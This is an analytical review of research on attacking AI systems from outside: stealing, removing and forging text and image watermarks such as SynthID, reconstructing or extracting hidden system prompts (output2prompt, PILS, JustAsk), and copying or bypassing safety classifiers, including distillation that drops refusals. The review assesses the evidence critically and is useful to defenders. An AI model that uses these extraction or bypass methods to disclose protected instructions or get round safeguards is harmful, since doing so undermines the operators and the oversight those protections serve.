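An outsider usually does not know which of the preceding tokens determine the green list. The 2024 method blends several guesses into one fixed scoring rule, which *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a weakness. Its own method, Adaptive Stealing, keeps the guesses separate and chooses between them at each word.

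They tested it with 10,000 watermarked texts, fewer than earlier methods needed, from two small open models, OPT-2.7b and Llama 3 8B. The attacker again had no detector. The three watermarks were a red-green scheme, SynthID-Text and a scheme called Unbiased, which adjusts probabilities rather than scores. The table gives the share of texts that each detector recognized when set to flag 1% of ordinary text. The ranges cover both models and two sets of prompts.

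| Text | Red-green | SynthID-Text | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine marked text | 100% | 100% | 97–100% |
| Marked text after ordinary paraphrasing | 5–27% | 7–19% | 3–7% |
| Marked text after paraphrasing with stolen rules | 2–3% | 1–4% | 0–1% |
| Forged text | 36–48% | 4–13% | 18–20% |

Zhang and colleagues correctly call the removal nearly perfect, but paraphrasing alone accounted for most of it. The stolen rules mattered more in the 2024 experiments on long texts, probably because a detector with more tokens to count can still find a mark that paraphrasing has weakened. For short texts, an attacker who only wants to remove the mark gains fairly little by recovering the rules.

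Forgery depends much more on the quality of the recovered rules, and the results are weaker. Fewer than half of the red-green forgeries passed, and for SynthID-Text at most about one in eight did. The 2024 method did worse, with 6% to 19% of its red-green forgeries passing. Its original success rate was over 80%, but the two studies used different amounts of data and different test conditions, so the figures are not directly comparable. The newer method needed 2,000 texts to match what the older one achieved with 10,000.

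In a further test, forgery was less successful when the green list depended on more preceding tokens. With one preceding token, forged texts had an AUC of 0.91, where 1 would mean that the detector scored every forgery above every ordinary text. With four, the AUC was 0.61, not much better than guessing. According to *Watermarking*, SynthID-Text generally uses a window of four tokens, which may partly explain why forgeries of its watermark mostly failed.

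The experiments covered only English and two small models that are now old. Strong forging also made the text noticeably less natural. A commercial provider's model would produce different text, and an attacker with a larger budget could collect far more than 10,000 answers, so forgery rates for SynthID-Text may be higher than the low rates measured.

### Detecting a watermark without its key

Detecting that a watermark exists takes far less data than learning its rules. Gloaguen and colleagues designed tests for three families of text watermark, each of which leaves a different trace in a model's answers.

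Red-green schemes make an arbitrary choice between words depend on the few words just before it, but not on earlier ones. An unmarked model's preferences rarely follow this pattern so neatly. With a fixed-length key that has k starting positions, n requests for the same text should produce on average

R(n) = k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

different answers. For a key of length 2,048, a thousand requests should yield about 791 different answers, and for one of length 256 only about 251, while an unmarked model would give close to a thousand. The remaining family keeps a record of recent contexts and switches the watermark off when one recurs, so its answers change depending on what the record contains.

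The researchers ran the tests on seven open models, both without watermarks and with various watermarking schemes. Over repeated runs, the typical result was positive only when the model carried a watermark from the family being tested for. At the GPT-4o prices of the time, a test cost less than $3 for red-green schemes, about 30 cents for fixed keys and about 10 cents for schemes that keep a record. Someone who wanted to forge the watermark would still have nearly all of the work to do after a positive result.

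They then ran the tests on three commercial models, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and did not detect a watermark in any of them. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The models may still have been watermarked, because the tests are not guaranteed to catch every scheme in the three families, and a provider could use one outside them. The test for schemes that keep a record also relied on an assumption about how often the provider cleared it.

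Those models are several generations old, so the result is only a historical baseline. In practice, claims of removal are now hard to check. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), tools that promised to remove Claude's watermark appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. Many only strip metadata or hidden characters, but the watermark is in the choice of words. Nobody outside Anthropic could verify the claims, because the company had not released a way to detect the watermark.

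### Removal and forgery from a single image

Some attacks on image watermarks do not need many outputs. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports on a tool that removes image watermarks even when the user does not know how the watermark is designed or whether the image has one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, cites an audit of watermarks for token-based image generators in which one marked image could be enough to remove or imitate the watermark without access to the key.

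Some watermarks are embedded in the starting noise of an image rather than in its pixels. An attacker can use a different image model to estimate the noise behind one genuine watermarked picture, then generate a new picture from that noise that still carries the watermark. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) finds that this estimate always contains some distortion, which limits when such forgeries succeed.

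According to *Reject and Report* (2026), watermarks that use fresh, random-looking noise for each image leave no shared pattern for averaging to recover. Yet in its experiments, one existing scheme still accepted up to 46% of forgeries that reused a genuine image's mark with a new prompt. Removing the shared pattern therefore does not prevent forgery on its own.

### The dispute over SynthID

In April 2026, a software developer said he had reverse-engineered SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated images. Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, covered the claim for the technology site The Verge. The developer said he found the watermark using 200 images from Gemini and some signal processing, without inside access. He also claimed that people could use his work to remove the watermark from generated images or insert it into other pictures.

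Further down, he claims less. He could not remove SynthID completely, and at best he could "confuse the decoder enough that it gives up". He praised the engineering and thought the system was meant to make misuse expensive rather than impossible. Six months earlier, Gowal and colleagues had similarly written that perfect security was impossible and that they had concentrated on making the main attacks difficult and costly.

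Google spokesperson Myriam Khan rejected the claim, telling The Verge, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Khan denied that the tool removes watermarks reliably, but did not say whether the developer had found some real part of the pattern. Weatherbed, who had not tried the tool, concluded that SynthID did not appear to have been reverse-engineered well enough for unskilled users to remove or add the mark.

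Gowal and colleagues explain that a trained network, the encoder, adds SynthID's mark after the picture is finished, but this does not settle whether the mark is content-agnostic. Yang and colleagues tested trained encoders of both kinds. RoSteALS adds much the same pattern to every picture, whereas HiDDeN adapts its pattern to each one. If averaging 200 images did reveal a pattern present in all of Google's output, SynthID's mark would be at least partly fixed. But an average shows only what the averaged images have in common, and an adaptive mark can look constant across similar pictures yet be quite different in an ordinary photograph.

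*MarkNull* (2026), a later independent study, reports that its removal methods defeated SynthID detection on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3. This is evidence that the mark can be removed, although the sample is small. It does not support the developer's account of how SynthID works, because the attack does not recover the watermark's pattern. His claim that people could insert the mark into other pictures matters more for trust in the system, and it remains unconfirmed.

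The *MarkNull* researchers had no access to Google's detection software, so they asked Gemini whether each image carried the mark. Gemini's answers have not always been reliable. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) described contradictory answers about one image that the White House had posted. In July, Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that Gemini repeated its answer about the first file in a chat when users uploaded others. Google said on July 16 that it had fixed the problem. A fault like this could distort a test on 20 images if the researchers checked several in the same chat.

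SynthID has held up well in everyday use. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell whose watermark survived screenshots and repeated sharing. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its own images in May 2026. As Tree-Ring's history showed, a watermark that survives screenshots may not resist someone who studies it, and wider adoption gives such a person more to gain.

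Outsiders can now check claims about SynthID more easily. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models*, reported the worldwide release of Google's detector for images and videos on October 7. A public detector also lets attackers check whether each attempt worked, and Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting queries per second.

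## Inferring system prompts from a model's answers

A system prompt is meant to change a model's answers, unlike a watermark, which should leave them looking the same. A customer who chatted with the garden shop's assistant for an afternoon would learn much of its prompt without trying. Language model inversion is the reconstruction of a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much of a prompt can be recovered and how much that depends on what the outsider can see.

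### Inference and disclosure

Inferring a prompt from ordinary answers is different from getting the model to disclose it. The system prompt and the user's question reach the model as one stream of text, so the model can quote its instructions as easily as the question. If it does, a single answer may reveal the whole prompt, without anyone having to aggregate many outputs.

Getting models to disclose their system prompts has worked for years. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports extracting "secret" system prompts from commercial products, including Claude and Bing Chat. The paper concludes that "prompts are not secrets" and reports that neither telling a model to keep its prompt to itself nor blocking answers that contained the prompt was enough to protect it.

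Some defenses look for suspicious questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, whose first stage judges each question by itself and flags attempts to extract the prompt. It would have no reason to flag a customer's question about slug pellets or about what the assistant can help with. But *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that the answers to general questions like these depend closely on the role and rules in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues limited their attacker to questions that ordinary users ask, so a filter on questions would find nothing suspicious to flag.

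### Reading a prompt from probabilities

In the first inversion experiments, reported in *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token (32,000 for Llama 2), rather than only its text. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's probabilities at later points in the passage. Far from the replaced word, the most likely next tokens hardly changed, but the replacement still had some effect on the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

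They then trained a second model, called an inverter, on more than two million prompts paired with the probabilities Llama 2 gave for the next token after each prompt. Given only these probabilities, the inverter reproduced 27% of unseen prompts word for word for the basic version of Llama 2 and 23% for the chat version. A comparison inverter that received one written answer instead reproduced none. In 2023, hiding the probabilities therefore seemed to protect a prompt's exact wording fairly well.

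However, the comparison inverter's failed reconstructions were often close to the original prompts. Its reconstructions averaged 90.2 out of 100 for cosine similarity, against 93.6 for the inverter that had the probabilities. To compute this score, researchers use another model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the angle between the two lists. Identical texts score 100, and a paraphrase scores nearly as high.

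### Using written answers alone

Zhang and colleagues replaced the probabilities with more text. Their method, output2prompt, gives the inverter 64 written answers produced under the same hidden prompt. In principle, the answers combine by Bayes' rule. If they are independent once the prompt is fixed, the probability that the hidden prompt is x, given answers y₁ to yₙ, is

P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ P(x) × P(y₁ | x) × … × P(yₙ | x)

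P(x) is how plausible the prompt was before anyone saw an answer, and each further term is the evidence from one answer. The inverter learns to approximate this formula from examples instead of computing it, and Zhang and colleagues needed only 30,000 training prompts.

On the chat version of Llama 2, output2prompt scored an average similarity of 96.7, compared with 93.5 for the log-probability method. The log-probability method had more exact matches, 26.6% against 21.1%. The 26.6% comes from Zhang and colleagues' own comparison. Morris and colleagues reported 23.4% for the same chat model, so a gap of a few points between methods means little. An outsider who saw only the model's text could therefore recover the gist of a short prompt at least as well as one who saw the probabilities for a single token.

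More varied answers improved the reconstruction. When the researchers made the model's sampling less random, the overlap in wording between the reconstructed and original prompts fell from 56.9 to 45.0, as would be expected if the answers repeated each other more.

But most of these prompts were short instructions of the kind users type, and the safeguard here is the system prompt. Results for system prompts depend heavily on where the prompts came from. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write thousands of system prompts, each about 200 tokens long, from the names and descriptions of real apps. An inverter trained on these reached a cosine similarity of 98.1 on unseen prompts from the same source. On prompts from actual apps in the GPT Store, OpenAI's marketplace for customized chatbots, the similarity fell to 89.9 and the overlap in wording from 36.8 to 6.4.

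The P(x) term probably explains much of this gap. GPT-3.5 wrote the training and test prompts from the same instructions, so the inverter had already learned how such prompts are usually worded and only had to fill in the subject. Real developers write less predictably. Training on 50 more real prompts did not improve the scores, although only 29 were left for testing.

### What a similarity score can miss

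Zhang and colleagues also tested their inverter on longer prompts, and the result casts doubt on cosine similarity, the main measure of success. The hidden prompts averaged 433 tokens and the reconstructions only 204, less than half the length. Yet the cosine similarity was 97.4, almost the same as the 97.8 for prompts of the length the inverter had trained on. The researchers take this as a sign that the reconstructions capture the essence of a prompt. But a reconstruction can capture the essence of a list of rules and still omit some of them, and the score barely fell despite the missing text, so it can't be used to confirm that the rules were kept.

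*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) does not report cosine similarity, because it tends to be too high to separate good methods from bad ones. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, since researchers use different models to turn text into numbers.

Exact match has the opposite fault, because it counts a reconstruction with one wrong comma as a failure. An exact match is also much harder to achieve on longer prompts. If an inverter got each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 30-token prompt exactly 21% of the time and a 200-token prompt about once in 28,000 attempts. Experiments show a similar drop, although real errors are not independent. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) recovered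 10.4% of users' prompts exactly from a single answer, averaged over eight collections. With eight answers per system prompt, they recovered only two of 500 exactly (0.4%). In the same test, output2prompt recovered none, although its cosine similarity was above 91. Ye and colleagues' method also needs the target model's weights.

A better test of functional recovery is to run the reconstructed prompt and see what the model does. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, did this for short user prompts. They trained an inverter to predict each token from the ones that follow it, so that it could start from an answer and generate the prompt backwards. When they fed the recovered prompts back to the target model, 62% of the new answers matched the originals exactly, compared with 24% for the best version of output2prompt. Yet output2prompt's recovered prompts had the higher cosine similarity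 (89.4 against 86.1), so ranking the methods by similarity in meaning would have favored the one that reproduced the model's behavior less faithfully.

### Why the gains stop at 64 answers

Increasing the number of answers per prompt from 64 to 256 barely changed output2prompt's scores and did not close the gap between meaning and wording. This seems to count against the third premise, that information accumulates over many outputs.

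One reason may be that many prompts are nearly equivalent, so even many answers barely help tell them apart. A model told "You are a gardening assistant" will behave much like one told "Act as a gardening assistant". Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce the answer 2.

Small differences in wording may still leave a trace, but one that rarely shows up in the text. Morris and colleagues found much of the lingering information in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 0.6% chance of turning up at a given position in 64 samples, and a 2.5% chance in 256. Someone who can see the log-probabilities can read the token's probability directly. Someone with text-only access would need tens of thousands of samples to estimate it, so going from 64 to 256 helps little.

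The plateau also reflects the limits of the inverter, and Suhail and colleagues' results suggest that text-only access can yield more than 21.1%. Their backward-writing inverter recovered 65% of prompts exactly from a single answer, while the best version of output2prompt recovered 25%. The conditions were favorable, since the prompts were 25 to 30 tokens long and the target, Qwen3-0.6B, was a very small model with the same architecture and vocabulary as the inverter. With answers from Llama 2, exact recovery fell to 17%, and the test did not include system prompts. Even so, using a better inverter improved recovery far more than adding answers had.

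So the plateau is weak evidence that exact recovery is impossible, and somewhat stronger evidence that functional recovery needs few outputs. With only two answers per prompt, output2prompt had a higher cosine similarity than the log-probability method.

Neither a better inverter nor more of the same answers can recover an instruction that did not affect those answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that makes a model act as a historical analyst until the user types a keyword, then as a futurist. An outsider who does not know the keyword would reconstruct only the historian instructions. Safety rules are often hidden in the same way because they apply to requests that most customers never make.

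### Following the probabilities over many tokens

Nazir and colleagues returned to log-probabilities and combined them across the tokens of a single answer, in a method called PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences). Earlier work had used the probabilities for only one token, partly because the full set for each token is large. PILS relies on the fact that most of that set is redundant.

Just before a language model chooses a token, it has reduced everything it has read to a list of D numbers, h. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores to probabilities that add up to one. If wᵢ is the row of the matrix for token i, then for any two tokens

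log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

The left side is a difference between two log-probabilities, and the right side depends only on h and the fixed matrix. About D such differences therefore contain the same information as the full set. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that roughly 4,600 log-probabilities can replace the full 100,277. This reduction let them give the inverter the probabilities for dozens of consecutive tokens.

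The table compares the three kinds of output, all with the chat version of Llama 2 as the target. Overlap in wording is scored from 0 to 100.

| What the inverter received | Short prompts recovered exactly | Overlap in wording, short prompts | Overlap in wording, GPT Store system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for one token (Morris and colleagues) | 23% | 58.3 | – |
| 64 written answers (Zhang and colleagues) | 21% | 56.8 | 6.3 |
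| Probabilities for 64 tokens (Nazir and colleagues) | 51% | 79.4 | 10.8 |

On a separate collection of programming requests, output2prompt recovered 17% of prompts exactly and PILS recovered 60%. Part of the gain may come from training, since PILS trained on about two million prompts and output2prompt on 30,000. But Nazir and colleagues also tested the same inverter with different numbers of tokens. Trained on 16 tokens, it recovered 40.5% of prompts exactly when given 16 and 45.4% when given 32. The benefit of more tokens eventually leveled off, as it had with written answers, but at a much higher rate of exact recovery.

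They attribute the benefit to models echoing their prompts. A chat model often restates what it was asked, and a word from late in the prompt may not affect the answer until many tokens in. In one example, the inverter could detect "afraid" in the hidden prompt once the answer reached "fear".

System prompts remained much harder to recover. An overlap of 10.8 is better than 6.3, but both are far from a copy of the text. Further training on 50 examples raised PILS's overlap to 16.4. Nazir and colleagues suspect that developers' training makes chat models less likely to repeat a system prompt, and they think a large collection of real system prompts would improve the results considerably.

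To obtain enough log-probabilities from a commercial service, PILS also needs a setting called logit bias, which lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Providers can block the attack by removing the setting, though legitimate users then lose it too. In 2025, some providers had removed it and others had kept it. A trained PILS inverter also does not transfer well to other models. When Nazir and colleagues applied one trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, its reconstructions shared fewer tokens with the hidden prompts than output2prompt's did.

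### Testing for a known prompt

A company that suspects a rival of copying its system prompt has an easier problem, because it already has the text and only needs to confirm that the rival is using it. *PromptCOS* (2025) presents a test that needs only written answers, whereas earlier methods needed intermediate outputs such as token probabilities. Before deploying the prompt, the owner adjusts it so that a particular question produces a distinctive answer, similar to the canary string. The owner later asks the suspect app that question and compares the answer with the expected one.

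*SkillCODER* (2026) applies a similar idea to skills, the reusable packages of instructions that AI agents load for particular tasks. The owner sends pairs of questions that differ only in whether they contain a valid cue, and gives each pair a score between −λ and 1 for how much more the expected response appears with the cue than without it. If a service does not use the skill, its scores should average zero or less. When the owner requires an average of at least τ over n independent pairs, the chance of wrongly accusing such a service is at most

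exp(−2nτ² / (1 + λ)²)

With λ = 1 and τ = 0.3, the bound is 1.1% for 100 pairs and about one in 8,000 for 200. Evidence accumulates across pairs, as the third premise describes, and this works well here because the question has only two possible answers. The bound covers only false accusations and doesn't measure how often the test would catch a real copy. Neither method would help an outsider identify an unknown prompt, because the owner has to prepare the text in advance.

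### When every answer agrees

For most commercial products, outsiders have no original system prompt to compare a reconstruction with. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had this problem with the 41 models they tested in *Just Ask*. Their automated agent, JustAsk, tries to get models to disclose their instructions and adapts to their replies. Although this is a disclosure method, the researchers used agreement among several answers to decide whether it had found anything. By that measure, it succeeded with all 41 models.

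Each model's consistency score was the average of two similarities, one between the answers it gave when the agent repeated the same approach and one between its answers to different approaches. A score of 0.7 or more out of 1 counted as success. The reasoning is that a real prompt gives every answer the same text to draw on, while invented answers should differ.

But a model can also give the same invented answer every time. Developers train nearly all chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a model without a system prompt could describe itself in those terms whenever someone asked about its rules. Zheng and colleagues classed 68% of their extractions as weak, meaning they contained little beyond the model's identity and such general principles. Another 29% had detailed structure and specific rules, and only one model, Grok, provided the actual text of its system prompt.

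Some of the consistent answers were wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named a company other than their developer as their maker, and six of them never gave the right name in repeated attempts. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training data contaminated with other models' outputs. If they are right, those answers came from training and not from a hidden prompt. Averaging the attempts does not remove the error, because they share it.

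The main text of the paper does not establish that every target model had a hidden system prompt. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and 29 of the 41 were open-weight models or community modifications. Developers who use such an interface can normally supply a system prompt or leave it out. The researchers also concede that the consistency score measures agreement, not accuracy.

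The results are more convincing where the true prompt is known. xAI had published Grok's system prompt, and the text JustAsk extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the published version. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the similarity to a copy taken from the software package was 0.94. Two other programming tools have public source code, so the researchers could look up their prompts. The similarity was 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI but only 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. JustAsk can evidently recover real prompts, though more completely for some products than for others.

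Zheng and colleagues also found that consistency and true similarity rose together over the course of a conversation, with a correlation of 0.94. This supports the consistency score for models that have a system prompt, but many of the 41 may not have one, and the finding doesn't establish how those models would score. Running JustAsk on models known to have no system prompt and counting how many pass 0.7 would test this. Without that figure, "41 out of 41" shows that the models describe themselves consistently, but there is evidence that the description matches a hidden prompt for only a few of them.

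### Telling the model to keep quiet

In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave known system prompts to four leading models of early 2026, so they could measure accuracy directly. Without any defense, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the true prompt. Adding a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered this average by 6.0%, to 0.676, while adding a detailed description of the known kinds of attack lowered it by 18.4%, to 0.587.

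The 6% and 18% figures are changes in a similarity score, not the share of attacks the defenses stopped. They are also averages over four models that behaved differently. With the plain instruction, similarity fell from 0.790 to 0.682 for Grok 4.1 Fast but rose from 0.600 to 0.616 for Claude Opus 4.5. It is hard to judge how much protection a score of 0.587 represents without knowing what two unrelated system prompts would score.

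*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) was more favorable to defensive instructions, finding them effective at preventing extraction. That study used attack prompts written by hand, while JustAsk changes its approach when an attack fails. The models and measures also differed, but the pattern is common in security. A defense that stops a fixed list of attacks may be much less effective against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defense works and adjusts to it.

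Disclosure also did better than inference in a direct comparison. Zheng and colleagues hid a 1,168-token prompt in four models and gave each method three attempts. Similarity to the hidden prompt ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for JustAsk and from 0.36 to 0.67 for a trained inverter. The three-attempt limit favors a method that can get the prompt in one answer, whereas output2prompt normally uses 64. Still, for prompts this long, disclosure seems to be the greater danger at present. Inference matters more where a product accepts only preset questions or a filter catches requests for the prompt.

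### Hiding the wording but keeping the behavior

Another kind of defense makes the system prompt useless if it leaks. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the prompt with a "soft prompt", a set of numbers fed to the model in place of words. An optimization process adjusts the numbers until the model answers sample questions as it did under the original prompt, while keeping the numbers unlike the original's numerical form. Someone who extracts the soft prompt should learn nothing readable from it.

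*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang et al., 2025) works on the same principle. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 264 pairings of a language model with a system prompt. It protected 94.7% of the prompts from the extraction attacks they tried, compared with 42.8% for the next-best defense. This is a much larger effect than Zheng and colleagues measured for defensive instructions, although the two studies counted success differently. Zhuang and colleagues counted a prompt as protected if the attacker could not use the extracted text to reproduce the task or read sensitive details.

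Using a replacement prompt protects the original from disclosure. But the replacement has to preserve the assistant's behavior for the product to keep working, and inference starts from that behavior. If the replacement produced exactly the same distribution of answers as the original, then by Bayes' rule every answer would carry exactly as much information about the original prompt as before. Real replacements are less precise, so some wording may become harder to infer. A shop's assistant would still recommend the same slug pellets, though, and a patient customer could still learn which ones by recording its answers.

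### Secrecy and publication

Companies have reason to keep system prompts secret because writing a good one takes skill and testing, and a rival who obtains it can clone the product. Zheng and colleagues add that a prompt may spell out when the model should refuse and which exceptions apply, so a person who reads it can shape a request to fit an exception. They describe extracting the prompt as the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack. This is plausible, but their main experiments measure how much of a prompt is recovered, not how much more often someone who has it gets past the model's refusals.

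Some leading companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic has released those of its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after saying that someone had changed the prompt without authorization and made the chatbot raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. Users can then see which rules a company has written and notice when they change. The published prompts also gave Zheng and colleagues one of their few reliable checks.

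Publishing a system prompt weakens its safeguards more if they depend on secrecy. If the garden shop's prompt offers a staff discount to anyone who types a certain word, that word works like a password, and publishing the prompt would let any customer claim the discount.

Whether a customer has read an instruction not to explain how to poison animals does not affect whether the model follows it. But if the prompt makes an exception for professional pest controllers, publishing it lets every customer learn what to claim. Keeping the prompt secret would have delayed the exception's discovery, but the exception was weak anyway, because the assistant cannot check anyone's profession and a customer might have tried the claim by chance.

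Replacing a leaked prompt protects little more than retraining a classifier does. In both cases, the new version has to forbid mostly the same things as the old one, so what a reader learned still applies.

Publishing system prompts also has limits. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own apps, and businesses like the garden shop write their own prompts, which they don't have to show anyone. A published prompt is only the company's account of what it runs. An outsider who has it no longer needs to reconstruct an unknown prompt, but still has to check whether the product uses the published one.

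## Learning a safety classifier's boundary from its verdicts

An outsider can learn much less about a safety classifier than about a system prompt, because the prompt influences every sentence of an answer, while the classifier only allows or blocks the answer. Each verdict shows which side of the decision boundary an exchange is on, but not how close it is to the boundary. If a chat assistant answers a question about slug pellets and refuses one about poisoning a dog, a boundary lies somewhere between the two. It may not be the classifier's boundary, because a refusal can have other causes.

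### Copying the boundary and finding a gap in it

Building a working copy of a safety classifier requires learning how it judges every kind of input that matters, while getting one forbidden answer requires only one input that it wrongly allows. Suppose a classifier blocks 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful requests. A surrogate that blocks all 10,000 agrees with it 99.99% of the time but doesn't help anyone find the request that gets through. Someone who finds that request by chance has learned almost nothing about how the classifier judges the other 9,999.

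*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, describes an automated attack that gets past the strongest deployed classifiers using only their verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute announced the work in February 2026. The attack sets off many flags, which a good copy of the classifier would let an attacker avoid, but it shows that a classifier may still be bypassed even if nobody can copy it.

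### What the guardrail study copied

Guardrails are the rules and filters that keep a chat system's answers within limits. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report reverse-engineering the guardrails of three commercial systems, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Their surrogate, a small open model from Meta, achieved a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, and the queries cost less than $85.

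The rate measures how often the surrogate and the original agree on a multiple-choice test of values covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions, not how often they give the same verdict on requests. Two systems could agree on nearly all of the test's questions and still block different requests. Meta had also trained the surrogate to be a safe assistant before the experiment began, so it would probably have given many of the same answers without any copying.

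The study also tested the systems with two kinds of hostile prompt, jailbreaks and prompt injections, and compared how harmful the answers were. Prompt injections try to slip in instructions that the developer did not give. The table shows the scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta. Lower scores mean safer answers.

| System | Original, jailbreaks | Surrogate, jailbreaks | Original, injections | Surrogate, injections |
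|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the surrogates' scores were between 2.4 and 8 times as high as the originals'. The scores were much closer on injections, and when GPT-4o scored the answers, the surrogates' were slightly safer than the originals'. But two systems can have the same average score and fail on different prompts, and studying a safeguard through a copy requires both to fail on the same ones.

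In a further test, the surrogates distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy. They are evidently decent filters, but they could still differ from the one ChatGPT uses.

It is also unclear whether the researchers copied a filter. Their paper describes a guardrail as a separate component that edits or rejects the model's output, but they could query only the finished products. ChatGPT's answers reflect the combined effect of its trained refusals, its system prompt and any filters, and the surrogate learned from those answers. That might suit an attacker, who has to get past the whole system anyway. But the study is weak evidence about classifiers, because the researchers did not isolate one or count how often the surrogate and the original blocked the same requests.

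### A medical model that learned no refusals

A copy can also end up without the safeguard. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and the model that supplies the answers is the teacher. The whole process cost about $12. The questions were harmless, and the researchers deliberately excluded refusals from the training data.

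They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the teacher, the surrogate and the original Llama model, and used Llama Guard to classify the responses. It marked 43 of the surrogate's responses as unsafe (86%), compared with 33 of the teacher's (66%) and 23 of the original Llama's (46%). The surrogate and the teacher received different verdicts on ten requests, and in all ten the surrogate's response was the one marked unsafe.

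Jahan and Sun conclude that the teacher's medical ability carried over to the student but its safety behavior did not. The claim about safety assumes that the teacher, Meditron, had safety behavior to pass on, and it is hard to tell how much it had. On a larger set of 5,000 harmful prompts, Llama Guard marked 49% of Meditron's responses as unsafe and 48% of the original Llama's, so the teacher was no safer than the student had been before training.

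Meditron looks much more careful by a different measure. It gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the 50 requests, while the original Llama answered 78% and the surrogate 94%. But if Meditron declined 86% of the requests and 66% of its responses were unsafe, then at least 52% of its responses were both refusals and unsafe. Perhaps many of them warned the user but gave useful information anyway. Until someone explains this overlap, neither figure reliably measures the teacher's safety.

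The comparison of Llama before and after training does not depend on the teacher. Unsafe responses rose from 46% to 86% on the small set and from 48% to 65% on the large one. Training on harmless medical answers evidently weakened Llama's existing caution.

The evidence that the surrogate learned medicine from Meditron is weaker. On harmless questions, its answers scored 0.42 for similarity to Meditron's on BERTScore, a measure of likeness in meaning, while the original Llama's scored 0.50. On a second similarity measure, the surrogate scored slightly higher than Llama, 0.35 to 0.32. By both measures, the surrogate's answers were most like those of the model it started from. These scores don't measure medical competence, since a surrogate could give correct answers in quite different words.

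### When imitation carries a safeguard across

In an earlier study, *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) found that imitation made a model's answers milder. They also started from Llama 3 8B and used two public collections of prompts made for safety research. On one collection, the model's toxicity score fell from 7.92 to 4.87 with ordinary imitation and to 3.55 with their own method. Scores for insults and threats fell too, but profanity and severe toxicity rose slightly with their method.

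These scores came from Perspective, an automated tool that rates how abusive a text is, so a politely worded recipe for poison would score well. The study did not count refusals or look for a boundary. Its results table also leaves out the imitated model's own scores, so readers cannot tell how much of that model's tendency to avoid abusive language the copy acquired.

The three studies are hard to compare because they used different teachers and different measures of safety, but differences in their training data could plausibly explain the results. Liang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues used prompts that tend to trigger safety behavior, and their surrogates learned some of it. Jahan and Sun's surrogate was trained on no refusals and became less safe. Similarly, a surrogate trained on thousands of the garden shop assistant's replies about roses and slugs would learn nothing about how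 the assistant responds to a person who wants to poison a dog.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that attacks developed on a surrogate image classifier can work on the original, but only if the surrogate's training data closely resembles the original's. An outsider who wants to copy a safety classifier would find this condition hard to meet, because the developer's examples of harmful requests are usually private.

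How much a missing safeguard matters depends on what the copy is for. A rival who only wants the medical knowledge may not care, and someone who wants an unrestricted model will prefer the copy without it. The public is worse off in either case. But an attacker who hopes to learn how the original refuses can't learn that from a copy that never refuses.

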